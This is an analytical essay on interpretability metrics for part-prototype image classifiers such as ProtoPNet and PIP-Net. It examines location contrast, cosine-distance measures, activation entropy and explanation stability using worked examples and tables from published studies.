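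The perfect score also doesn't depend on what the prototypes mean. If 49 channels each responded at a different fixed cell of the grid, whatever the photograph showed, their PALC would be 100%. Their average PLC would be 4.67, slightly above the 4.57 for random placement because no two channels share a cell. This is higher than PIP-Net's actual PLC, even though the channels would provide no information about the bird.

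But exclusivity is the purpose of PIP-Net's design. Nauta and colleagues use the softmax to push each patch's shares close to 0 or 1, so that the patch belongs to one prototype, because a part that is either present or absent is easier to interpret than one that is 50% present. They were inspired by a theory that people recognise objects by dividing them into components. A user who looks at five PIP-Net crops will not see the same cell five times, and it makes no difference to that user whether the architecture or the training is responsible. Schlinge and colleagues have good reason to count this as an improvement in interpretability.

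The reply justifies the design, but it doesn't justify inferring from a perfect PALC that the prototypes have distinct meanings. For PIP-Net, the score mainly confirms that the softmax and the alignment loss work as intended. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the inference. It presents YoursProtoP, a network based on PIP-Net, and describes the same one-prototype-per-patch rule, but reports that users often find parts in PIP-Net's explanations that lack conceptual clarity.

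### When two good prototypes belong in the same place

A cardinal's beak is red and cone-shaped. A network could reasonably have one prototype for the colour and another for the shape, and both should respond in the same cell. Their PLC would be 0, and so would their PALC if they had no other strong matches, even though they give the user two different reasons.

PIP-Net could not represent this beak well with separate prototypes for colour and shape. The two channels would have to share the same cell, so each would have a presence score of about 0.5, and the alignment loss would penalise the split. The network does better with one prototype for a red, cone-shaped beak, but that prototype is less reusable. Covering every combination of three colours and three shapes takes nine combined prototypes, which location contrast favours, even though six separate ones would be enough.

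Cell size matters for the same reason. A cell in the 7 by 7 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels and can easily contain both the eye and the beak of a small bird. PIP-Net then has to use a single prototype for the cell, whether for the eye, the beak or both together. On PIP-Net's original 28 by 28 grid, each cell corresponds to only 8 by 8 pixels, so the eye and beak would usually fall into different cells. Exclusivity is therefore a greater drawback for PIP-Net on Schlinge and colleagues' coarser grid, but PALC doesn't measure this drawback, because merged prototypes overlap no more than separate ones do.

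PLC values from different grids are not comparable either. On a 28 by 28 grid, random placement gives an average distance of 18.6 cells instead of 4.57. In pixels, the two distances are nearly the same, at 149 and 146. Comparing PIP-Net at both resolutions therefore requires converting cells to pixels.

No single distance is right for every pair of parts. An eye and a beak are close together on any bird, while a beak and a tail are far apart. An explanation based on the eye, beak and crown may be better than one based on the beak, tail and a leaf, but it will have a lower PLC. A fairer target would be the distance between parts that people have marked in the images.

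### The same comparison in pixels

PLC and PALC describe places in the feature map. Since a cell's vector can also depend on pixels outside its own square, two prototypes in different cells may still respond to some of the same pixels. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge et al., 2025) compares the saliency maps instead. Each of the five strongest prototypes gets the smallest box that contains the pixels in its map above the 95th percentile. The visualisation location change (VLC) is one minus the intersection over union of two boxes.

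ProtoMask, a variant of ProtoPNet, is designed to tie prototypes to definite regions of the image. A segmentation model first divides the photograph into masks, for example of a head or a whole bird. ProtoMask then crops the image around each mask and passes each crop through the backbone separately. Each crop yields one vector, and a prototype's similarity score comes from the crop that matches it best. Pixels outside that crop cannot affect the match. ProtoMask also has a diversity loss, which pushes prototypes of the same class apart.

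Meinert and colleagues trained all the models on birds, cars and Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds. The VLC scores, in per cent, are averages over four runs; those for ProtoMask use masks from the segmentation model SAM2:

| Dataset | ProtoMask | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 21.58 ± 3.33 | 54.98 ± 1.38 | 28.45 ± 25.92 | 86.81 ± 0.20 |
| Stanford Dogs | 20.30 ± 0.73 | 54.22 ± 8.82 | 62.59 ± 14.48 | 81.90 ± 0.68 |
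| Cars196 | 20.22 ± 1.70 | 58.91 ± 3.50 | 52.98 ± 24.07 | 86.01 ± 0.37 |

PIP-Net again scores best, but no longer perfectly. On the birds, pairs of its boxes have an average intersection over union of about 13%, whereas its patterns in the feature map did not overlap at all in Schlinge and colleagues' measurements. Both studies rank the three older models in the same order on the birds. The studies share some authors and use the same software library, which weakens this confirmation.

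ProtoPool's results are unstable. On the birds, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average. Not cropping the pictures to the object beforehand lowers ProtoPool's VLC on the cars from 53% to 11%, but changes PIP-Net's VLC by no more than about three percentage points on any dataset.

VLC also has a weakness, because the boxes around two prototypes' highlighted regions can overlap even if the highlighted pixels do not. Schlinge and colleagues note that their saliency method tends to highlight several small regions instead of one large one, and a box around scattered regions can cover much of the photograph. ProtoPNet's maps look particularly dispersed. Meinert and colleagues say it is unclear whether the saliency method is imprecise or the prototype responds to such a wide area.

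ProtoMask has the lowest VLC on every dataset in the table, despite its diversity loss. With SLIT, another segmentation model, it scores 17% on the birds, 25% on the dogs and 17% on the cars. Meinert and colleagues suspect that the masks cause the low scores. A prototype needs a region that the segmentation model finds consistently in pictures of the same class, and often the only such region may be the whole animal. Many prototypes then represent the whole animal, and their boxes nearly coincide.

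Despite this duplication, ProtoMask was about as accurate as PIP-Net. With SAM2 masks, it classified 79.4% of the dogs and 73.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 78.0% and 74.4% for PIP-Net. On the bird images, its saliency maps also overlap the background less (30%, compared with 62% for PIP-Net), so some of PIP-Net's high location contrast probably comes from prototypes that respond to the surroundings.

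## Are the prototypes far apart in the embedding space?

Location contrast can miss duplicate prototypes, and it can penalise distinct prototypes that belong in the same place. Comparing the prototypes' vectors should help with both problems, because two vectors should be close in the embedding space only if they represent similar image content, wherever it appears.

### How the distances are averaged

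Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine distance between prototypes of different classes, and between the feature vectors nearest to those prototypes. They describe both measures in words and print no formula. Schlinge and colleagues therefore reconstructed the calculation, and they added a version for prototypes of the same class. Let d(p, q) be the cosine distance between two prototypes, K the number of classes and Pₖ the set of prototypes for class k:

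- prototype distance within classes = (1/K) Σₖ [average of d(p, q) over all pairs of different prototypes in Pₖ]
- prototype distance between classes = (1/K) Σₖ [average of d(p, q) over all p in Pₖ and all q outside Pₖ]

For the two feature distances, the nearest feature vectors take the place of the prototypes.

Suppose one class has the prototypes (1, 0) and (1, 1), and another has only (0, 1). The cosine distance within the first class is 0.29. The two distances between the classes are 1 and 0.29, which average 0.65.

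The formulas require every prototype to have a class, but ProtoPool and PIP-Net share prototypes among classes. Schlinge and colleagues therefore assign prototypes to classes by the class of the photograph. The set for the red-bellied woodpecker, for example, contains the five strongest prototypes from each test picture of that species. It can include a prototype that ProtoPNet learned for a different woodpecker. A prototype that two species share belongs to both sets, so the formula never compares it with itself, and sharing alone does not lower the prototype distance between classes.

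### Nearly 0 for two models and nearly 1 for the third

The first preprint gives these average cosine distances for the bird pictures:

| Model | Within classes | Between classes |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| ProtoPool | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIP-Net (features only) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

ProtoPool does better on NICO, the dataset with ten kinds of animal, where the distances between classes rise to 0.13 for its prototypes and 0.16 for its features.

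Schlinge and colleagues see the low values as a sign of a small, densely clustered embedding space in which classes are hard to separate. In their view, sharing prototypes makes ProtoPool's space even more compressed than ProtoPNet's. They think NICO is an exception because basic shapes are enough to tell many kinds of animal apart, so a network that learns mostly shape and colour can still separate the classes.

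But the prototypes must differ in ways that matter to the networks, even if these differences barely show up in the cosine distance of 0.00. If the prototypes were identical, they would all have the same similarity score in any given picture. The class totals would then differ only through the class weights, and the network would choose the same species every time. With 200 species, it would be right about 0.5% of the time, whereas ProtoPool is right 67% of the time. Identical prototypes would also peak in the same cell, but the peaks of ProtoPNet's five strongest prototypes are on average almost two cells apart.

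### How a common offset hides differences

If all vectors lie in a small region far from the origin, they point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine distances are therefore close to 0, regardless of how the network uses the differences between them.

ProtoPNet's design makes this likely. Chen and colleagues end the feature extraction with a sigmoid function, which turns every value into a number between 0 and 1. After projection, each prototype is a copy of such a feature vector, so its entries are all positive too. Schlinge and colleagues re-implemented the networks from the original code, so their version probably has the same sigmoid, although they don't mention it in their description of the network.

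The vectors (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) have a cosine distance of 0.003, which rounds to 0.00. Subtracting their average, (0.5, 0.5), leaves (0.02, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.02). These point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, the maximum. The squared Euclidean distance is 0.0032 both before and after the subtraction.

Even this small gap changes the similarity score considerably on ProtoPNet's logarithmic scale. With ε = 0.0001, a cell identical to the first vector has a similarity of 9.21 to it but only 5.72 to the second. The table would still show a distance of 0.00 between two such prototypes.

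We can estimate the size of this effect for the vectors of 128 numbers that Schlinge and colleagues used. For two vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, as *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) shows in an appendix. For two vectors of equal length L, it is 2L² times the cosine distance. If all 128 entries are around 0.5, L² is about 32, so the squared Euclidean distance is about 64 times the cosine distance:

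| Cosine distance | Squared Euclidean distance | ProtoPNet's similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.00016 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.0016 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.9 |

Under this assumption, the first three rows would all appear as 0.00, although they range from a perfect match to a fairly weak one. ProtoPNet's distance of 0.01 between classes would be a large gap for the network.

The assumption of 0.5 may be wrong, since Schlinge and colleagues do not report the average level of the features. If most entries were close to 0 and a few were large, the offset would be small and the low distances would be more worrying. More generally, if the entries vary independently around a common level m with standard deviation s, the expected cosine distance is about s²/(m² + s²). A distance of 0.01 then means that s is about a tenth of m, and ProtoPool's 0.13 on NICO means that s is almost 40%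 of m. So the features on NICO vary much more relative to their common level. But a lower level would have the same effect on the cosine distance as a larger spread, and only a larger spread would move the prototypes further apart for the network.

The difference between ProtoPNet's 0.01 and ProtoPool's 0.00 is even less informative, because a slightly higher common level in ProtoPool would be enough to produce it even if the space were not compressed.

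Subtracting the average vector before measuring would remove the offset, but it could exaggerate trivial differences. In the example with two numbers, the centred vectors would still have the maximum distance of 2 even if they were a thousand times shorter. Comparing the Euclidean distance between two prototypes with the distances at which they match real patches would be safer. In the woodpecker example, the best head match had a squared distance of roughly 0.0015. If the squared distance between two prototypes is much smaller than that, they are near copies for the network. ProtoScore, the benchmark for whole-example prototypes, uses Euclidean distance, but without such a reference value.

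### Why PIP-Net's distances measure something else

PIP-Net has no prototype vectors, so Schlinge and colleagues report only its feature distances. Each cell vector lists the shares that the softmax gives to the channels. If different channels dominate two cells, the distance between the cells is close to 1, whatever the channels detect. For example, the distance is 0.99 for the shares (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9).

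Schlinge and colleagues recognise that PIP-Net's feature distance can be understood as how much prototype activations overlap. The distance therefore largely measures again the exclusivity that already gives PIP-Net its perfect PALC, but they count it as further evidence of disentanglement.

PIP-Net's softmax also removes any offset shared by all channels. Suppose two cells have the raw values (10, 6) and (6, 10) in two channels. Their cosine distance is 0.12 before the softmax and 0.96 after it. If we add 100 to all four values, the distance before the softmax falls to 0.0007, but the distance after it is still 0.96. ProtoPNet has no such step, so a shared offset in its features changes its distances. We therefore can't conclude from the distances of 0.01 for ProtoPNet and 0.96 for PIP-Net that PIP-Net's backbone separates bird parts better.

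PIP-Net's lower value between classes probably comes from shared channels. If the same channel dominates a cell in a picture of a cardinal and a cell in a picture of a tanager, the distance between the two cells is almost 0. The average would be 0.96 if this happened in one pair in 25 and the other pairs did not overlap at all.

Two pictures of the same species should share dominant channels even more often, yet the distance within classes is 1.00. Each species has about 18 test pictures. If the same five channels were strongest in all of them, and the calculation compared all 90 feature vectors with one another, about a fifth of the pairs would be nearly identical and the average distance would be about 0.81. The calculation therefore seems to compare only vectors from the same picture, or only one vector per prototype, but the published formula does not make clear which vectors are compared.

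### When cosine distance is the right measure

Cosine similarity can also be arbitrary for other kinds of embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed this in 2024 for matrix factorisation, a method that recommender systems use. Such a system might use the dot product of a user vector and a film vector to predict how much the user will like the film. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine distance is 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the two films move to (10, 1) and (10, −1) and their cosine distance falls to 0.02.

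*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* accepts this result but disputes the general warning against cosine similarity that Steck and colleagues drew from it. It attributes the problem to a mismatch between the measure and the training objective, and argues that the problem disappears if the vectors are constrained to length 1 and trained with an appropriate objective.

Their proof does not apply directly to ProtoPNet, because stretching one coordinate would change the Euclidean distances and therefore the network's scores. But moving all features and prototypes by the same amount does leave every score unchanged. If the vectors in the earlier example were moved to (0.12, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.12), still within the range of the sigmoid, their cosine distance would be 0.077 instead of 0.003. Two networks that make identical decisions could thus differ 24-fold on this measure. ProtoPNet also has the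 mismatch that the defenders of cosine similarity describe, so both sides give reason to distrust its cosine distances.

One remedy is to train the network with the measure that will later judge it. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, replaced ProtoPNet's Euclidean distance with an angular similarity. This made training much less sensitive to the choice of settings. The accompanying *Appendix* (Moffett, 2026) gives results for the bird pictures with three backbones, here for the models with the best validation results:

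| Backbone | Accuracy, Euclidean | Accuracy, cosine | Prototypes, Euclidean | Prototypes, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 78.6% | 1,983 | 1,062 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 86.5% | 1,682 | 829 |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 73.4% | 2,134 | 809 |

To find the reason for the improvement, the researchers also trained models that keep ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula but first rescale all vectors to length 1. These models came within one percentage point of the cosine models in every combination of backbone and dataset except VGG-19 on the birds. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ignoring the vectors' lengths, which suggests that the lengths are of little use for classification.

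In a network that scores matches by cosine similarity, small distances between prototypes would be evidence of duplication. If the cosine distance between two prototypes is 0.01, their scores for the same cell can differ by at most 0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1. In ProtoPNet, the scores of two prototypes at that distance can be almost the same or very different.

### Prototypes that are closer together can be better

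Even with a suitable measure, a larger distance between classes is not always an improvement. Wang and colleagues built a network with two sets of prototypes, modelled on the support vector machine, a classifier that relies on the training examples closest to the boundary between classes. Their "support" prototypes lie near this boundary, and a closeness loss pulls those of different classes together. Their "trivial" prototypes lie far from the boundary, and a discrimination loss pushes them apart. Wang and colleagues introduced their measures to check that the two losses had worked, not as scores to maximise.

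On cropped bird pictures, the results with two of the backbones were:

| Backbone and prototypes | Prototype distance between classes | Feature distance between classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, support | 0.73 | 0.93 | 81.8% |
| VGG-19, trivial | 1.00 | 0.92 | 81.2% |
| ResNet-34, support | 0.65 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| ResNet-34, trivial | 1.00 | 0.95 | 82.5% |

The support prototypes are closer together but classified slightly better with all six backbones that Wang and colleagues tried on these pictures. Their activation is also more concentrated on the bird. On uncropped pictures, the average activation outside the bird was 29% of the activation inside it for support prototypes, compared with 34% for trivial ones. Some trivial prototypes for the Laysan and Sooty Albatross had learned the sea surface behind the birds. Prototypes of backgrounds that differ between species are easy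 to keep far apart, but they poorly explain why a bird is an albatross.

These distances are far larger than the 0.01 in Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet, partly because Wang and colleagues trained directly on the similarity between prototypes. Their feature extraction for the cropped birds also ends in a tanh function, whose values range from −1 to 1, so the features need not share a positive offset.

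### Duplicate prototypes within a class

Distances between prototypes of the same class should be considered separately, because duplicates add nothing to an explanation. A highly accurate network can still have duplicate prototypes, since it may recognise a species by its head alone.

ProtoPNet's training may even encourage such copies. The backbone can lower the cluster loss by moving all the features of a class closer together, including those of different parts of the bird. The separation loss penalizes closeness only between classes.

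The classification loss can also reward duplicate prototypes. Suppose a species' head looks much the same in every picture but its tail varies, so that a prototype can match the head at a squared distance of 0.01 and the tail only at 0.1. With ε = 0.0001, a head prototype scores 4.6 and a tail prototype 2.4. The class weights stay fixed at 1 during this stage of training, so replacing the tail prototype with a second head prototype raises the correct species' total by 2.2. Projection can then turn near copies into exact ones, because two prototypes may have the same nearest training patch.

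Other researchers have found duplicate prototypes without relying on cosine distance. Wang and colleagues write that duplication often occurs in the ProtoPNet family because nothing guarantees diversity. Nauta and Seifert cite a count of more than 200 identical or similar prototypes, which is based on what the prototypes show. ProtoPNet's weak location contrast on the birds also suggests duplication. Schlinge and colleagues are therefore probably right that ProtoPNet's prototypes are redundant, even though the cosine distances are weak evidence of it.

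The duplicates are too few to explain the average distance of 0.00. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 prototypes are copies, one in each class. The ten prototypes in a class form 45 pairs, so one identical pair lowers the average distance by only about 2%. For the average to be near 0, nearly all pairs must be close. A common offset would explain this more easily than a few hundred duplicates.

Several later networks are designed to prevent duplicate prototypes during training. According to *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, 2022), TesNet compares patches and prototypes by cosine similarity and has a loss that pushes the prototypes of a class towards right angles to each other. Wang and colleagues adopt this loss. If the columns of a matrix P are the prototypes of one class, scaled to length 1, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of PᵀP − I, where I is the identity matrix. Each pair of prototypes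 adds between 0, if they are at a right angle, and 2, if they are identical. Zhu and colleagues instead obtain the parts of each class by clustering features from large pretrained vision models.

A network trained with the right-angle loss should have a distance within classes close to 1, whether or not a person could tell its prototypes apart. After projection, every prototype in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool is a copy of a particular training patch, so researchers could instead count how many prototypes of a class come from the same patch, or from the same part of the bird in different pictures. It would be harder to design a network to do well on this count.

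## What does the entropy of a prototype's scores reveal?

A prototype can lie far from all others in the embedding space and still respond to almost every photograph. It would then give no reason to choose one class over another. Location contrast and vector distances cannot detect this problem because they only compare prototypes to each other. Schlinge and colleagues added activation entropy, which is computed from a single prototype's scores across all the test images.

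### From thousands of scores to one number

The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the prototype's similarity score on every test image.
2. Divide all the scores by the largest one, so that the highest becomes 1.
3. Sort the results into ten bins and find the share of images in each, h₁ to h₁₀.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy, −Σ hᵤ log hᵤ, where an empty bin counts as 0.

The entropy is low if most images fall into the same bin and high if they are spread over many. Schlinge and colleagues consider low entropy good. They have in mind a prototype that is clearly present in the images of certain classes and clearly absent from the rest, so few scores lie in between. They take high entropy to mean that the prototype has no discriminative pattern.

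Four simple cases show how the measure behaves. The entropies use logarithms to base 10, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the rescaled scores:

| Scores over the test images | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same on every image | 0 | 0 |
| High on 5%, near zero on the rest | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| High on half, near zero on the rest | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Evenly spread from zero to the maximum | 1 | 0.29 |

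In the second case, the 5% of images in the top bin contribute 0.05 × 1.30, or 0.065, and the other 95% contribute 0.95 × 0.022, or 0.021.

The prototype in the first case gets the best possible score, although it gives the user no information. It might, for example, respond to the outline of any bird. PIP-Net's tanh loss would not prevent this, because a channel that is present in every image keeps that loss close to zero. Reporting the share of images in the top bin alongside the entropy would expose the problem, since the share would be 100% for this prototype and 5% for the second one.

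### The scores of the three models

The average entropies over four runs are:

| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Cars196 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.00 |
| NICO | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.00 |

On AwA2, ProtoPNet has an entropy of 0.88 and ProtoPool 0.85, while PIP-Net's stays low. Pruning ProtoPNet changes its entropy by at most 0.02 on any dataset.

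Entropy does not measure fluctuation, so PIP-Net's low entropy does not establish Schlinge and colleagues' conclusion that its scores fluctuate least. In the table of four cases, the prototype that scores high on half the images and near zero on the rest has the largest standard deviation, but less than a third as much entropy as an even spread. PIP-Net's low entropy is compatible with scores that jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

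The result surprised the researchers, who had expected prototypes shared among classes to fluctuate more. Sharing raises the entropy slightly for prototypes that are either clearly present or clearly absent. A prototype present in one of 200 equally common species would have an entropy of 0.014, and one present in ten would have 0.09. Both values are small compared with the gap between PIP-Net's 0.34 and ProtoPNet's 0.99, so entropy depends far more on how sharply the scores divide than on how many classes share the prototype.

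The best entropy a useful prototype can reach also depends on the dataset. If a prototype responds only to its own class, and each class has equally many pictures, its entropy is 0.014 with 200 species but 0.14 with the ten kinds of animal in NICO. A perfect detector for an attribute that half the AwA2 pictures show would have an entropy of 0.30. So a lower entropy on one dataset than on another doesn't necessarily mean the prototypes are better.

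ProtoPNet's drop from 0.99 on the birds to 0.54 on NICO goes against this effect, so it probably reflects a real change in the scores. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that entropy rises with the difficulty of the task. NICO is the easiest of the four datasets, which fits this suggestion, but ProtoPNet also has far fewer prototypes there than for the birds. The datasets differ in too many ways to separate the two explanations. The order of ProtoPNet and ProtoPool also reverses on NICO, even though ProtoPool's prototypes are much farther apart there by cosine distance.

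### Which logarithm?

Schlinge and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm in the entropy formula. The base does not affect the order of the models, but it changes what the numbers mean. One way to see this is to ask how many equally filled bins would give the same entropy:

| Reported entropy | Bins, base 10 | Bins, base e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (ProtoPNet, birds) | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 0.91 (ProtoPool, birds) | 8.1 | 2.5 |
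| 0.75 (ProtoPool, NICO) | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.54 (ProtoPNet, NICO) | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.34 (PIP-Net, birds) | 2.2 | 1.4 |

With ten bins, the maximum entropy is 1 in base 10 and about 2.30 in base e. The reported values suggest base 10, since they are all below 1 and ProtoPNet's 0.99 does not vary between runs, as we would expect of a value near the maximum. However, the same paper writes "log" for the natural logarithm in its formula for PIP-Net's output, as do most programming libraries. Checking QuanProto, the researchers' published code library, would settle the question.

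If the entropy was computed with base-10 logarithms, ProtoPNet's 0.99 on the birds would be close to the worst possible result. At least 3% of the images would have to be in the top bin, so a typical prototype would come within a tenth of its best score on more than 100 of the roughly 3,500 test images, although its own species has only about 18.

In base e, the same 0.99 could come from a prototype that behaves in almost the opposite way, responding nearly equally to every bird. A bell-shaped distribution of scores has this entropy if its standard deviation is about 6% of the maximum score. Making the prototype respond more equally would lower its entropy, and so improve its result on this measure, while making it even less useful.

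The base of the logarithm matters for PIP-Net as well. In base 10, a prototype whose scores fall into only two bins has an entropy of at most 0.30, so an average of 0.34 means that at least some prototypes have intermediate scores. In base e, a prototype that is clearly present in about 11% of the pictures and clearly absent from the others has an entropy of 0.34, so the average would be consistent with parts that are either present or absent.

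The paper also does not say whether the bins begin at zero or at the prototype's lowest score, which can change the entropy greatly. If the rescaled scores are spread evenly between 0.91 and 1, bins that begin at zero put all the images in the top bin and give an entropy of 0, while bins that begin at 0.91 spread the images across all ten and give the maximum entropy.

### The effect of the score formula

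The three models also compute their scores differently, and entropy depends on the formula as well as on what the network has learned. ProtoPNet's score, for example, is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose a prototype's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 6.5, so that its entropy in base 10 is 1. If we use the ratio itself, the ranking of the images stays the same. But most of the ratios are small compared with the largest one, so about 65% of the images fall into the lowest bin and the entropy drops to 0.59.

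The prototype has not become better at telling birds apart. PIP-Net's softmax, which pushes shares towards 0 or 1, has a similar effect on its scores. Some of the gap between PIP-Net and ProtoPNet may therefore come from how each network scales its match scores. That weakens the claim by Schlinge and colleagues that low entropy indicates a better separated embedding space.

Dividing by the maximum causes two other problems. First, a single unusual image can determine the result. If 1,000 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the entropy is 1, but adding one image with a score of 10 pushes all the others into the lowest bin and reduces the entropy to 0.003. Using only test images reduces this risk in ProtoPNet by excluding the most likely outlier, the training image that supplied the prototype and therefore matches it perfectly. Second, the division hides how strong the original scores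 were. A PIP-Net channel whose scores never exceed 0.02 could have the same entropy as one whose scores reach 1.

### Entropy without class labels

The entropy of a prototype's scores depends only on the number of images in each bin, so randomly swapping scores between images leaves it unchanged. Schlinge and colleagues describe it as a measure of "class discriminativeness", but the formula doesn't use the images' classes.

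Suppose a test set has 200 species with 20 pictures each. One prototype scores high on every picture of ten woodpecker species and near zero on all others. Another scores high on just one picture of each species. Both score high on 200 of the 4,000 pictures, so both have an entropy of 0.09. But a high score on the first prototype narrows the species down to ten, while a high score on the second gives no information about the species.

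A measure that uses the labels, such as the class-conditional entropy, can tell the two prototypes apart. We calculate the entropy within each species and take the average. It is 0 for the woodpecker prototype, because all pictures of a species fall into the same bin, and 0.09 for the other. But it is also 0 for a prototype that gives every picture the same score.

Subtracting the class-conditional entropy from the ordinary entropy removes this flaw. The difference is the mutual information between the score and the species, here again in base 10:

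| Prototype scores high on | Entropy | Entropy within species | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pictures of one species | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
| All pictures of ten species | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| One picture of each species | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| All pictures of 100 species | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The mutual information between a prototype's scores and the class cannot exceed the ordinary entropy of the scores. A prototype with low entropy can therefore carry little information about the class, which is the opposite of the intended reading. Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 2.30 units of information in base 10, so if each prototype has an entropy of 0.34, it takes at least seven prototypes. High entropy is a fault only if the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the class.

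Small test sets make mutual information hard to estimate. With about 18 pictures of each bird species and ten bins, the scores will seem related to the species by chance. This spurious mutual information is roughly 0.1 by a standard approximation for a prototype whose scores fill all the bins. Researchers can correct for it by shuffling the species labels, recalculating the mutual information and subtracting that from the original estimate.

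Mutual information helps with this problem only if one of the two quantities is the class. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which presents a classifier that explains its decisions by retrieving similar stored images, measures normalised mutual information between the input images and the prototypes. It estimates the entropies from the distances between nearest neighbours, so it needs no bins. The network scored best on four of five datasets, but on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a model trained to reconstruct its input did better. Prototypes score higher on this measure when they preserve the visual details of a particular image, including details unrelated to its class.

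### An outside classifier

The separate classifier that Nauta and Seifert proposed uses all the prototypes together. It could be a simple linear model that takes a table of similarity scores, with a row for each image and a column for each prototype. Researchers could also use another neural network to predict the class from the cropped image patches.

For these networks, a linear classifier trained on all the scores would largely repeat what the last layer already does, so the networks' own accuracy is a rough version of the test. That accuracy does not follow the entropies. On the birds, ProtoPNet (entropy 0.99) is only about four percentage points less accurate than PIP-Net (0.34). On NICO, ProtoPNet (0.54) and ProtoPool (0.75) are almost equally accurate. Prototypes whose scores look undiscriminating individually can evidently discriminate well together.

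The test would be more informative if the outside classifier received only the five strongest scores in each image, because those are what a user sees. Researchers could also remove one prototype's scores at a time. Two copies of a beak detector have the same mutual information with the species, so each looks useful on its own, but removing one would barely reduce the classifier's accuracy. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype that contributes nothing to the prediction may also be unnecessary in the original network, where removing it would shorten the explanation.

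Using labels does not guarantee that a prototype represents a sensible part, however. Wang and colleagues found prototypes for the sea surface behind albatrosses, which could do well on any of these tests because the background helps to predict the species.

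## Do similar inputs get similar explanations?

A continuity test compares the explanations for two versions of the same photograph, such as the woodpecker picture before and after a phone compresses it. The prototypes, their scores and the places where they respond should stay nearly the same.

### A limit on how fast an explanation can change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) gave this idea a precise form in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. An explanation method e is locally Lipschitz continuous if, for every input x₀, there are numbers δ and L such that

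‖e(x) − e(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x₀‖ for every x within a distance δ of x₀.

L limits how much the explanation can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose an explanation is a list of five similarity scores. If noise moves the image by a distance of 0.1 and the list by 0.3, L must be at least 3 for that image. The limit applies only to nearby inputs, since a woodpecker and a truck need not have similar explanations.

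Researchers estimate L by searching the neighbourhood of a picture for the input that changes the explanation most. *Harnessing value from data science in business* (2021) notes that both δ and L depend on the picture, and that no value of L suits every purpose. L is therefore mainly useful for comparing methods.

Blurring an explanation is an easy way to get a low L. SmoothGrad, for example, explains a decision by averaging the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that its L is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If G is 10, raising σ from 0.5 to 5 lowers the limit from 10 to 1. More noise always lowers the limit, but the explanation then averages over inputs that resemble the photograph less and less.

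L describes the worst case, whereas most tests of part-prototype networks add mild random noise and report the average change. If an explanation stays the same for 999 of 1,000 altered copies of an image and changes completely for the other one, the average change is only 0.1%, but the worst is 100%. The average matters more for ordinary camera noise, and the worst case matters more if someone is trying to deceive the network.

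In part-prototype networks, small changes also affect a prototype's score and its location differently. The score is the highest value in the similarity map, so it can't change by more than the cell that changes most. The location can jump after an arbitrarily small change, so no finite L can bound how far it moves relative to that change. Suppose a prototype's similarity is 4.00 at a bird's head and 3.99 at its tail. If the value at the head drops to 3.98, the score falls by only 0.25%, but the location moves from the head to the tail.

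### Compression, crops and rotations

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can be very unstable. They compressed photographs with JPEG, which discards fine detail. The patches looked similar to people before and after compression, but their scores could drop drastically. In another experiment, they lowered the scores by adding imperceptible adversarial noise, which is computed to mislead the network.

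ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula probably contributes to these drops, because it is steepest for the best matches, which are the ones an explanation shows. With ε = 0.0001, a patch at a squared distance of 0.001 from a prototype scores 6.8. If compression increases that distance to 0.01, the score falls by about a third, to 4.6. The same increase in unsquared distance, about 0.07, would lower the score of a patch at a squared distance of 0.25 by only 12%.

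Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and data augmentation, which both add altered pictures to the training data, made ProtoPNet more stable. According to Nauta and Seifert, these methods also lowered its classification accuracy.

Measuring accuracy on altered pictures does not reveal the problem, because a network can evidently keep giving the right answer while the scores behind it change. Nauta and Seifert describe a test of ProtoPNet and ProtoPShare, a variant that merges similar prototypes. Even large changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and perspective lowered both networks' accuracy only slightly.

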